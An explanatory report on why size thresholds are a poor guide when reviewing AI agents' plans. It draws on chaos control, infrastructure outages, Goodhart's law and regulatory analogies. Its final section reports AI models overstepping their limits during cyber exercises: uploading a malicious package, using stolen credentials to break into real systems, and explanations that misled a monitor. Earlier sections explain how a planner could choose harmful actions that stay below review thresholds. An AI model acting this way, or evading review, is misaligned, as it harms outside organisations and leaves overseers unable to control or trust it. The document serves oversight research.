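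According to NASA's account of the mission, the spacecraft began firing its thrusters in June 1982 to leave its orbit and explore the tail of the Earth's magnetic field. It then flew past the Moon five times. On the last pass, on 22 December 1983, it came within about 120 kilometres of the surface, and the encounter sent it towards the comet. It arrived on 11 September 1985 and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet. Nave, in *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*, writes that it passed about 8,000 kilometres behind the nucleus and spent about 20 minutes in the comet's tail.

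The thrusters only had to adjust where and when the spacecraft met the Moon. The Moon's gravity then caused most of the change in course, because a slightly different approach leads to a very different departure. The encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006) attributes the mission's success to chaos in the spacecraft's free motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon. The amount of fuel used in a burn would have been a poor guide to where the spacecraft would end up.

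ISEE-3 was also an unusually favourable case. Engineers know the laws of gravity very precisely, little in space disturbs a spacecraft, and the controllers could correct ISEE-3's path many times.

### A worked example with the doubling map

The doubling map makes it easier to compare what a planner and a reviewer need to know. It is an illustration rather than a model of any real plan. The rule is

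x → 2x mod 1

The operator doubles the number and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, the sequence is 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Every small difference doubles at each step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

After 20 steps, a difference has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about one million. A nudge of up to 10⁻⁶ at the start can therefore move the final position anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a nudge, a system that starts at 0.3 is at 0.8 after 20 steps. If the planner first adds 0.00000029, the system ends near 0.1. If it adds 0.00000067, the system ends near 0.5. Both nudges are less than a millionth, and a reviewer who knew only that the nudge was that small could not tell which outcome the planner had chosen.

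The planner can choose the outcome only if it measures the starting position precisely enough. To land within 0.01 of its target, it needs a measurement accurate to about 0.01/2²⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁸. An error of 10⁻⁷ would make it miss by about 0.1.

Now suppose the reviewer can measure the starting position only to within 10⁻³. The next table shows how the errors grow if neither of them measures again.

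| Steps ahead | Reviewer's possible error | Planner's possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0000003 |
| 10 | forecast lost | 0.00001 |
| 20 | forecast lost | 0.01 |
| 27 | forecast lost | forecast lost |

The reviewer's forecast fails after about ten steps, while the planner can still aim accurately at step 20. But the planner's measurements are 100,000 times as accurate as the reviewer's, and they extend the forecast by only about 17 steps.

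### Sensitivity alone does not give control

An agent that nudges a chaotic system without knowing its state will change what happens next, but it can't choose the result. Boccaletti and colleagues make this point about methods that apply a fixed or random disturbance regardless of what the system is doing. These disturbances can transform the system's behaviour and sometimes even make it regular, but the operator can't choose which regular behaviour appears.

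An agent that takes a small action without knowing the state of the system might trigger the worst outcome, but it is about as likely to prevent it. A planner that knows the state can reliably produce that outcome with an action of the same size. A reviewer therefore most needs to find out what the planner can measure, how accurately, and how well it can predict the effects of its actions.

The planner also needs a suitable way to act. *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves that small changes can steer a chaotic system to every state in its neighbourhood if the system also meets the Lie rank condition. Roughly, this means that the available adjustments and the system's own motion can together push the state in every direction. An extremely sensitive system can still fail this condition if the only parameter the planner can adjust has no influence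 in the direction that matters. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a similar failure in the method for holding a system on a cycle. If a parameter moves the target point only along its stable direction, small corrections can't counteract the instability.

### Correcting along the way

In the doubling-map example, the planner acted once and needed extraordinarily accurate measurements. Most control works differently. Ott defines control as feedback, in which the operator regularly measures the system and adjusts something in response. Each new measurement replaces a forecast that has become unreliable.

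Suppose the planner, like the reviewer, can measure x only to within 0.001, but can measure and act at every step. To keep the system on a particular path, it measures how far the system is from the path at each step and applies an equal and opposite nudge. This leaves an error of at most 0.001, which doubles to at most 0.002 by the next step, when the planner corrects it again. The nudges never need to exceed 0.003, and the system stays within 0.002 of the path for as long as the planner continues.

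The reviewer, who measured once and approved the plan, still cannot predict the system beyond about ten steps. This limit does not stop the planner from reaching a distant goal, because the planner only has to predict one step ahead each time. The reviewer has to predict the whole sequence, including corrections the planner has not chosen yet. A reviewer who knew the intended path could predict much more, because the planner's corrections keep the system close to it.

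This advantage lasts only while the planner keeps observing and acting. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* simulated the Ott, Grebogi and Yorke method on the logistic map between steps 50 and 150. The system stayed near the target while the control was on and became unstable again as soon as the control was switched off. An agent that has to submit its whole plan in advance, with no later measurements, faces much the same forecasting limit as its reviewer.

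Reviewing every correction would not solve the problem if the reviewer judged each one by its size. The corrections are all small, and their sizes depend mostly on noise and measurement error, so the reviewer could learn little from those sizes about where the planner is taking the system.

### Noise, model errors and many dimensions

Noise sets a minimum size for useful corrections. Ott and colleagues found that random disturbances hardly affect control if they are weaker than the available corrections. Stronger disturbances occasionally knock the system off its cycle, and the operator has to wait for it to return. If this happens often, the method fails. In the doubling-map example, if random disturbances of 10⁻⁴ hit the system at every step, a nudge of 10⁻⁶ would be useless unless the planner could make larger corrections later.

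Small errors in the planner's model are less of a problem. The 1990 targeting method still worked with small modelling errors, and Bollt explains that an operator can allow for them by recalculating the route at each step. But the model must be roughly right to begin with. If the rules of the system change, old records may point to cycles or paths that no longer exist.

The number of dimensions (variables needed to describe the state) can be a much greater obstacle. Kostelich and colleagues needed a library of 10,000 points for motion with a dimension of 2.8. Bollt notes that the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If each region has a radius of 0.1, covering a space of size 1 takes on the order of 1,000 regions in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

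Auerbach, Grebogi and colleagues (1992) wrote that the early control techniques faced a fundamental problem in systems with many dimensions, even when the chaotic motion itself had only a few. Their partial solution models only one or a few of the system's variables. Researchers later stabilised an oscillation across a whole computer model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, by making corrections at a single, carefully chosen place. Control is therefore sometimes possible in systems with many dimensions, but it depends on finding a simple pattern or a good place to act. When Boccaletti and colleagues published their review in 2000, controlling patterns spread across space, such as those in turbulent fluids, was still an open problem.

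None of these experiments or simulations involved an economy or a society. To steer a market or an election with tiny, precisely chosen nudges, a planner would have to measure its state repeatedly, find patterns that last long enough to be useful, and adjust something with a known effect. People also notice interventions and respond, which can change the rules the planner has learned. Deleting a production database involves none of these difficulties, because the planner only needs to know which volume holds the data and have permission to remove it.

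## Finding the steps in a plan that have outsized effects

Nobody can calculate the gain of every action in a company's computer systems, as one can for the doubling map. But a reviewer can often see what would make a step's gain high. A rough formula for a fault that spreads and lasts until someone removes it is

harm = places affected × harm per place per minute × minutes until someone undoes it

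If a fault costs a dollar a minute on each server, its total cost depends on how many servers it affects and how long it lasts, regardless of the length of the step that caused it. A fault that affects ten servers for ten minutes costs $100. If it reaches 10,000 servers and engineers need six hours to remove it, it costs $3.6 million.

### Six questions about each step

1. Is the step copied automatically to many places? Settings and security rules often reach every machine within seconds. One shared copy can have the same effect. In February 2026 a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all Gemini models led to nearly two hours of increased errors, according to the incident log of Google Cloud (2026).
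2. Does it grant or use broad permissions? These set the limit on what a mistaken command can damage. At PocketOS, the agent's token could delete anything.
3. Can someone undo it, and for how long? The reviewer also needs to know who can undo it and how long that would take.
4. Does it alter a default, a limit or a measurement on which later decisions rest?
5. Does it cross a threshold at which people or machines react? A payment that takes an account one cent below zero can trigger a fee and block the next payment.
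6. Do later steps inherit it? If one step puts the wrong bank details in an invoice template, every invoice that a later step sends will contain them.

The fourth question is easy to overlook because a step can make a sensor's reading misleading without changing the sensor. In October 2026, engineers at a British data centre opened a circuit breaker to repair one of the site's two power feeds. The sensor for that feed was on the supply side of the breaker, so it still detected voltage although no power was getting through. Because of that reading, the controller did not start the generators when the other feed failed. The batteries ran out within minutes, and Google Cloud services in the region were disrupted for about six hours.

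A "yes" means that the step's size is a poor guide to its consequences and that somebody should check what it affects, not that the step is dangerous.

### Updates that counted as data

CrowdStrike sells security software called the Falcon sensor. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company released two kinds of update. It put new versions of the sensor through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

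Updates to the sensor's detection rules had a much shorter release process. A program called the Content Validator checked them, and CrowdStrike sent them out without staging the release. The company needed to send these rules quickly to keep up with new attacks. It also classed them differently, and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes such an update as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver".

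On 19 July 2024 the company released two new sets of rules for detecting attacks that abuse the channels programs use to communicate. The rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This had done no harm before, because every earlier set had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. One of the new sets had a specific condition there. To check it, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, which took it past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

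The validator passed the update because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. A stress test in March and the four sets of rules released that spring had all used the wildcard. CrowdStrike said it sent out the new rules because of that test, those releases and its trust in the validator.

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems got stuck restarting over and over. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair those that had crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online. A reviewer who asked only whether CrowdStrike could withdraw the update would have missed how long recovery could take.

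CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company also tests every new set of rules, releases each one in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

Google carefully released the faulty code behind its June 2025 cloud outage, but did not take the same care with the data that triggered the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. On 29 May, Google added a new check to Service Control, the system that decides whether each request to its services is authorised and within quota. Engineers released the code region by region without problems, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy data arrived, and none arrived during the release.

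On 12 June a policy change containing unintended blank fields entered the database. Google had designed this database to copy its data worldwide almost instantly, so that quotas would be consistent everywhere. Within seconds, every region had the blank fields and Service Control was crashing repeatedly. Google did not publish the size of the policy change, and its report mentions no check of the data before it spread. Google said it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch for turning a feature on gradually.

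The failure disrupted Google Cloud and other products including Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Meet, and the incident lasted about five hours, according to Google's status page (2025). Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes. In one large region, though, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

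Google promised to spread such data gradually, even when there is a business reason to send it everywhere at once. It also promised to leave new features in critical programs off by default, and to redesign Service Control so requests can still go through when one of its checks fails.

### A gradual change with an immediate effect

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. In November 2025, a change to database permissions started an outage on that network. The change let users see information about tables they could already access (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were introducing it gradually to make the database more secure and reliable.

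One program used a database query to build a list of features, the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated traffic. The query did not specify a database, so once the permissions changed, it also returned entries from a second one. The list normally had about 60 features, but now it had more than 200. The software on Cloudflare's servers had reserved memory for at most 200, so it failed.

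Cloudflare built a new list every few minutes and sent it to its entire network, because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly. A reviewer who asked whether the permission change would be copied automatically to many places could honestly have answered "no". To get the right answer, the reviewer would have had to trace the change through the query and the list to the servers. The first question therefore has to cover what a step produces as well as the step itself.

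Introducing the change gradually even made the problem harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes and produced a good or bad list depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the failures began, and everything worked normally after nearly six. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

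On 5 December another configuration change, made to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange*, the plan that followed, Cloudflare admits a "serious gap" between how it released configuration changes and how it released software. Software had to pass several checks before serving traffic worldwide, while both configuration changes had gone to data centres in hundreds of cities at once.

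By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and automatically reverses a change if it finds any. If a server cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the old one where possible.

### An empty value that deleted customers' routes

Properly reviewed code can still fail in this way. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an error in a task meant to make Cloudflare's network safer. Some customers bring their own internet addresses, and Cloudflare tells other networks that it will accept traffic for those addresses, which it announces in blocks called prefixes. Engineers used to remove unwanted prefixes by hand, which was risky, so they wrote a cleanup task to do it.

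The task had to fetch the prefixes waiting for deletion. Its request included the right flag, `pending_delete`, but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as if the flag were missing and returned every prefix, and the task started deleting them all.

This change had gone through code review and testing, but both focused on what happens when a customer removes a prefix. The tests did not cover a task that deletes prefixes on its own, and the test data was too different from the real data to reveal the problem.

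The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of those belonging to customers. Nobody could reach the services behind them.

Some of the damage was harder to undo than the rest. Many customers could restore their own prefixes from a dashboard, and about 800 prefixes were back within two and a half hours. Cloudflare's engineers had to restore another 300 or so because the task had also removed their settings, and the last of these returned about five hours after the deletions began. Laravel, whose cloud service hosts web applications, had to wait for Cloudflare because its prefixes were locked and it could not use the dashboard (Laravel, 2026).

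Cloudflare planned to define such flags more strictly and to store snapshots that engineers can restore quickly. It also planned a circuit breaker that would automatically stop deletions if prefixes were disappearing too fast or in too many places. Because it would work regardless of why the deletions were happening, it would help against mistakes that no reviewer has thought of.

### A ten-step migration

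Suppose an AI agent proposes a plan for moving the records of a company's 200,000 customers from an old database to a new one. The company's applications can already read both formats. The plan has ten steps:

1. Let the migration account read, change and delete data in every company database.
2. Write the program that converts the records.
3. Write a guide to the new system for staff.
4. Set the program to record a blank contact preference as "may email".
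5. Convert the records and copy them to the new database.
6. Set the comparison between the old and new records to pass if no more than 2% of them differ.
7. Rename fields in 400 internal reports.
8. Switch all applications to the new database.
9. Remove the code that lets the applications read the old format.
10. If the comparison passes, delete the old database and its backups.

The table ranks the steps by the number of lines the agent writes or changes, and then by the answers to the six questions. Equal signs mark ties.

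| Step | Lines | Rank by size | What the questions reveal | Rank by answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grant access | 1 | 8= | Broad permissions, which steps 5 and 10 inherit | 4 |
| 2. Write converter | 1,800 | 2 | Step 5 inherits any mistake | 6 |
| 3. Write guide | 1,200 | 3 | Nothing | 9= |
| 4. Set contact default | 1 | 8= | A default that step 5 copies to 30,000 customers; a mailing program reacts to it; nobody can recall a sent email | 2 |
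| 5. Copy records | 6 | 5 | Uses broad permissions; steps 8 and 10 rely on the copy | 7 |
| 6. Set comparison limit | 1 | 8= | A measurement that decides whether step 10 runs | 3 |
| 7. Rename fields | 3,500 | 1 | Nothing | 9= |
| 8. Switch applications | 2 | 7 | Reaches every application at once, but the company can switch back within a minute | 5 |
| 9. Remove old code | 700 | 4 | Takes a day to undo | 8 |
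| 10. Delete old database | 3 | 6 | Uses broad permissions; nobody can undo it | 1 |

Ranking the steps by their answers takes judgement, because counting the "yes" answers would put step 4 first and rank the deletion in step 10 level with the copying in step 5, which the company could repeat. The ranking therefore starts with the two steps whose effects could be permanent. Next are the two that determine whether the deletion goes ahead and how much a mistaken command can affect. The switch is fifth because it affects the whole company but is easy to reverse.

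A rule that sends every step of more than 100 lines to close review would select steps 2, 3, 7 and 9. It would miss the five steps with the largest consequences, which together contain eight of the plan's 7,214 lines. Step 6 would permit errors in up to 4,000 customers' records, and step 10 would then destroy the originals. Step 4 would let the mailing program contact 30,000 people who never agreed to it.

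The rankings are closer for step 2. A conversion program of 1,800 lines could contain many mistakes, and a single one could affect every record. The program deserves a careful reading, though the company can correct any mistakes as long as the old database exists.

The reviewer could make the most dangerous steps much safer without reading long code. The company could limit the account to the two databases it needs. The program could record blank preferences as "may not email", and the comparison could require every record to match. The company could also switch one application first and keep the old database for three months.

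### What the questions miss

Reviewing each step separately can miss how the steps interact. In the migration, the company can reverse step 8 within a minute by switching the applications back to the old database. After step 9, the applications can no longer read that database, and restoring the code takes a day. If a serious fault then appears in the new database, the company can't switch back quickly, even though each step seemed reversible when the reviewer looked at it.

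A ten-step plan has 45 pairs of steps, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 combinations of two or more steps in total, so a reviewer can't examine them all. Looking for steps that share a database, an account or a way to undo them narrows the search, but it only helps find interactions within the plan.

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 came from a combination of factors that no single plan contained. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* lists the four factors Microsoft identified. A software change from July had introduced a hidden defect into the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams automatically moved its traffic to the gateway that also served the company's email system. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service when demand in North America reached its daily peak.

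None of this looked alarming by itself. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the July change had gone through the company's safe deployment process over several weeks and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Moving traffic between gateways was routine, and the missing capacity "had no impact on its own". Together, the extra load and the reduced capacity triggered the defect. As servers failed, their traffic moved to other servers, which failed too.

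IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers were affected at the peak and that email was down worldwide for almost 24 hours, and it cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses. The first question might have led a reviewer to notice how many services depended on the gateway, but it would not have revealed the defect. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they focused on less powerful machines.

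The answers to these questions also depend on what people know about the system. No one at CrowdStrike had noticed that the 21st field was unsafe, so no one could have told a reviewer. A reviewer who asked the questions would still have learned that the update would quickly reach millions of computers and could crash them. But the same was true of the four earlier sets of rules, which caused no trouble. A reviewer can therefore learn that a route for updates is dangerous without learning which update will cause harm. Where updates go out every few minutes, as at Cloudflare, people can't stop and examine each one.

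These failures also don't show how often the questions would raise false alarms, because they are on record only because something went badly wrong. Companies rarely publish reports on settings that reached every server and worked. A reviewer could estimate the false-alarm rate by applying the questions to a random sample of past changes without knowing how each turned out.

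## Why size thresholds fail against a planner that looks for small effective actions

A company might test its size threshold by taking a random sample of the small actions an agent could take and checking how many would do harm. Suppose a million actions fall below the threshold, and 100 of them would be severely harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would include none of those 100 about 90% of the time, so the company would probably conclude that the threshold works.

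The company would be nearly right about a planner that chose small actions at random, because such a planner would pick a severely harmful action once in 10,000 choices on average. But a planner that ranked the million actions by a harmful effect and took the top one would pick a severely harmful action every time, and that action would still be below the size threshold.

The planner doesn't have to examine all million actions. If it considers n of them at random and takes the most harmful, its chance of finding a severely harmful one is about

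1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Actions considered | Chance of picking a severely harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

This assumes that the planner can predict effects perfectly. Suppose it correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. An action picked at random from the roughly 10,100 it flags has about a 0.9% chance of being severely harmful, which is still about 90 times the chance without forecasts. If the planner wrongly flags only one harmless action in 10,000, that chance rises to 47%. A reviewer with equally good forecasts could use them to block the same actions.

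### Harm without harmful intent

Few planners would rank actions by the harm they do. But a planner that earns its reward by getting results at low cost may pick some of the same actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its monthly storage bill by at least $5,000 and prefers solutions that change few lines. The agent finds three:

| Option | Lines changed | Monthly saving | Saving per line | Side effect |
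|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress stored images | 900 | $5,400 | $6 | None |
| Move old files to cheaper storage | 150 | $6,000 | $40 | Old files take hours to open |
| Keep backups for one day instead of 90 | 1 | $5,500 | $5,500 | The company can't recover data if it notices a loss after two days |

If the agent chooses by saving per line, it takes the third option. Its score doesn't account for the backups, so it can choose this option without aiming to destroy data. A rule that requires close review for changes of more than 100 lines would catch the two safer options but not this one.

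A one-line action that achieves a lot acts on something where small changes have large effects, and those effects often extend beyond the planner's goal. Suppose a planner can choose from a million small actions, of which 1,000 have large effects, and 100 of those 1,000 are severely harmful. If it picks at random from the 1,000, it will choose a severely harmful action 10% of the time, 1,000 times as often as if it picked at random from the full million.

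The real proportion could be much lower. Many leverage points are also where a good engineer would act, since the best repair for a fault may be a single line. A preference for small, effective steps is therefore no sign that something is wrong with a planner, but it does make a step's small size poor evidence of safety. Penalizing the planner for each line it changes can strengthen this preference and encourage the planner to game the penalty.

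### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only measure a proxy M, and permits everything for which M is at least some number c. A size threshold fits the model if G is how safe an action is and M is how small it is.

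In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

If an action scores very well on a proxy for safety, such as small size, it is probably safe, but noise has probably also raised its score. The smallest actions are therefore less safe on average than their size suggests. This happens with any inexact measure, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly.

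The extremal variant arises when selection moves outside the range in which people observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. People observed the link between size and accidental faults in changes that programmers made in ordinary work, and a planner that searches widely may soon reach changes that no programmer would have considered. *Embedded Agency* says this variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

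Causal failures occur when someone acts on the proxy, or on whatever connects it to the goal. A teacher can raise grades by altering them, without teaching anyone anything. Likewise, if a company insists on small changes, developers may split a large change into pieces that are each easier to read but together have the same effect.

Adversarial failures involve a second party with goals of its own. A planner that knows the size threshold and ranks the permitted actions by harm belongs here. So does the cobra effect, which gets its name from a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the changed incentive as

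agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's proxy

The agent with the storage bill resembles this case. The company added "change few lines" to the agent's goal. This gave the agent a reason to look for plans that change few lines, and the threshold offers no protection against those.

The damage such a search can do depends on how extreme the rare cases are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If the distribution of these gaps has a long tail, optimising the measure can lead to worse results on the goal.

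Suppose the damage from small actions follows a bell curve, with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $2. The worst of 100 actions would then cost about $15, and the worst of a million about $20, so even a large search would not find one that does much damage. Now suppose that one action in 100 costs more than $100, one in 10,000 more than $10,000, and one in a million more than $1 million. The worst of a million would typically cost around $1 million. Systems that absorb small changes are like the first case, but the PocketOS deletion and the CrowdStrike update suggest that many computer systems are closer to the second.

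People can also make harmful code look innocent on purpose. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest had to write clear, innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaved in a specified way. In studies of sabotage, expert readers have missed harmful changes that looked minor.

### Small errors in company accounts

Accountants, environmental authorities and banks have all applied size thresholds to people who knew where the threshold was. Accountants call an error in a company's financial statements material if there is a good chance that it would matter to a sensible reader. Many companies and auditors used a rule of thumb that errors of less than 5% were immaterial.

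Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies in the US, complained in a speech that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then argued that the effect was too small to matter. The speech, quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, led to new guidance from the SEC's staff.

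That guidance, the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), lists small errors that the 5% rule could miss. A small misstatement might turn a loss into a profit, keep a company within the terms of a loan, earn its managers a bonus, conceal an illegal transaction or hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and the company earns $0.98, an overstatement of about 2% hides the shortfall. In most of these cases, someone reacts when a figure passes a particular level.

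The SEC's staff still accept a 5% threshold as a first step, after which the company and its auditor have to consider all the relevant circumstances. They have to assess each error separately and then all the errors together. One error can't cancel another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even when it overstates its costs by the same amount and reports the correct profit.

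Intent is also evidence that a small change matters. Managers who misstate a figure to influence reported earnings presumably believe the difference will matter to investors. A reviewer might similarly infer that a small change matters if a planner keeps returning to it when the task doesn't seem to need it.

But judgement leaves room for argument, and managers have often argued that errors well above 5% were immaterial. Thomson Reuters (2024) nevertheless reported that experts saw no need to change the guidance after 25 years, though they thought people might need better training in applying it. One of those experts, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, had designed the guidance.

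### Small projects in sensitive places

European law requires an environmental assessment before a country approves any project likely to have significant effects because of its nature, size or location. For some kinds of project, Ireland used area alone to decide whether to require an assessment. The limits were 70 hectares for planting new forest, 100 for reclaiming land and 50 for extracting peat. The European Court of Justice found in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, that these limits broke the law.

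Thresholds based on area did not account for location. Planting trees on an active blanket bog involves ploughing and draining it, which destroys the bog's ecosystem and can permanently remove rare habitats. The Court pointed out that even a small project can have significant effects where the surroundings are "sensitive to the slightest alteration".

The limits also missed small projects that added up to large ones. In the Burren, a limestone region rich in rare plants and archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four each. Nobody had assessed any of them. Several forestry developers could plant next to one another without an assessment if each planted no more than 70 hectares over three years. Ireland did not dispute that peat projects had never been assessed, even though small-scale extraction had become a mechanised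 industry.

Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the limits, and that the Burren sites covered a tiny part of the region. It also argued that an assessment could cost so much relative to the likely return that people would stop cutting turf on small bogs. The Court did not require proof of harm, because the defect was in the wording of the rules. But it rejected the Commission's complaint about sheep farming, because the Commission had not shown that grazing counted as a project.

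The Court suggested setting several size limits that vary with the nature or location of the project. Countries can now combine limits with case-by-case examination, and must take account of a project's characteristics, location and potential impact, according to guidance from Ireland's Department of Housing. An Irish parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2024) confirms that a project of any type or scale may need an assessment. A comparable rule for software might allow 500 changed lines in a staff guide without close review, but require close review of any change to the program that controls access to customer data.

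### Cash deposits below the reporting limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A limit on single transactions would miss customers who divide a large sum, so banks add transactions together. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, explains that a bank must treat several cash deposits on one business day as a single transaction if it knows they are for the same person. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, notes that this rule does not cover deposits on different days.

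In 1986 Congress made the purpose of the transactions decisive. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to arrange transactions to avoid a report, with up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that the offence covers transactions "in any amount". A bank must also report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect this purpose, though an amount close to $10,000 is not enough reason by itself.

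Purpose is harder to establish than size. According to the Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that structuring was illegal. Congress then removed that requirement.

Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem either. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, businesses such as cheque cashers and currency exchanges have to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) says that FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report customers who seem to be keeping their transactions below $1,000.

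The existing limit already led financial institutions to file about 21.5 million reports in 2025, according to a letter from US lawmakers described by the law firm Orrick (2026). The letter also cites a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. In September 2026, the Treasury was considering higher limits, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

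A reviewer of AI plans can copy the practice of adding transactions together by applying limits to the total of an agent's actions over a week. This would catch a large change split into many pieces, but not a single three-line deletion. The law against structuring is a less useful model because it relies on people's fear of punishment and on evidence of their purpose, and the agent with the storage bill was not trying to avoid review. The accounting and environmental rules are more useful because they depend on what an error or a project affects, whatever the intention.

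### Evidence from real intrusions

Someone could raise an objection like Ireland's about AI, accepting the selection argument but doubting that any real planner behaves dangerously enough for it to matter. The best evidence on this is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

All four happened during cybersecurity exercises that one outside partner had built. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target, and they ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

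In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.

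Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the four cases, it found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It has not yet studied the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

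These findings support the claim that a planner can do serious harm even when harm is not its goal. But the incidents did not test a size threshold, and the models were not looking for the smallest effective action. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and tried many things. They were also doing exercises that called for hacking, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

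The incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. This doesn't give a useful rate, because many of those runs probably offered no chance to reach an outside system. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation.

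The absence of concealment in these four cases is reassuring, but it is little evidence about future planners, which might behave differently and hide it better. Mythos 5's explanations misled one of Anthropic's monitors even though there was no sign of deliberate concealment. The monitor, which examines transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A reviewer who relies on a planner's account of why a step is harmless could make the same mistake.

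In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Its tests before release had not revealed signs of misbehaviour this serious, and it expects such testing to become harder as models get better at recognising evaluations.

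## Measuring where a plan leads: impact measures and their limits

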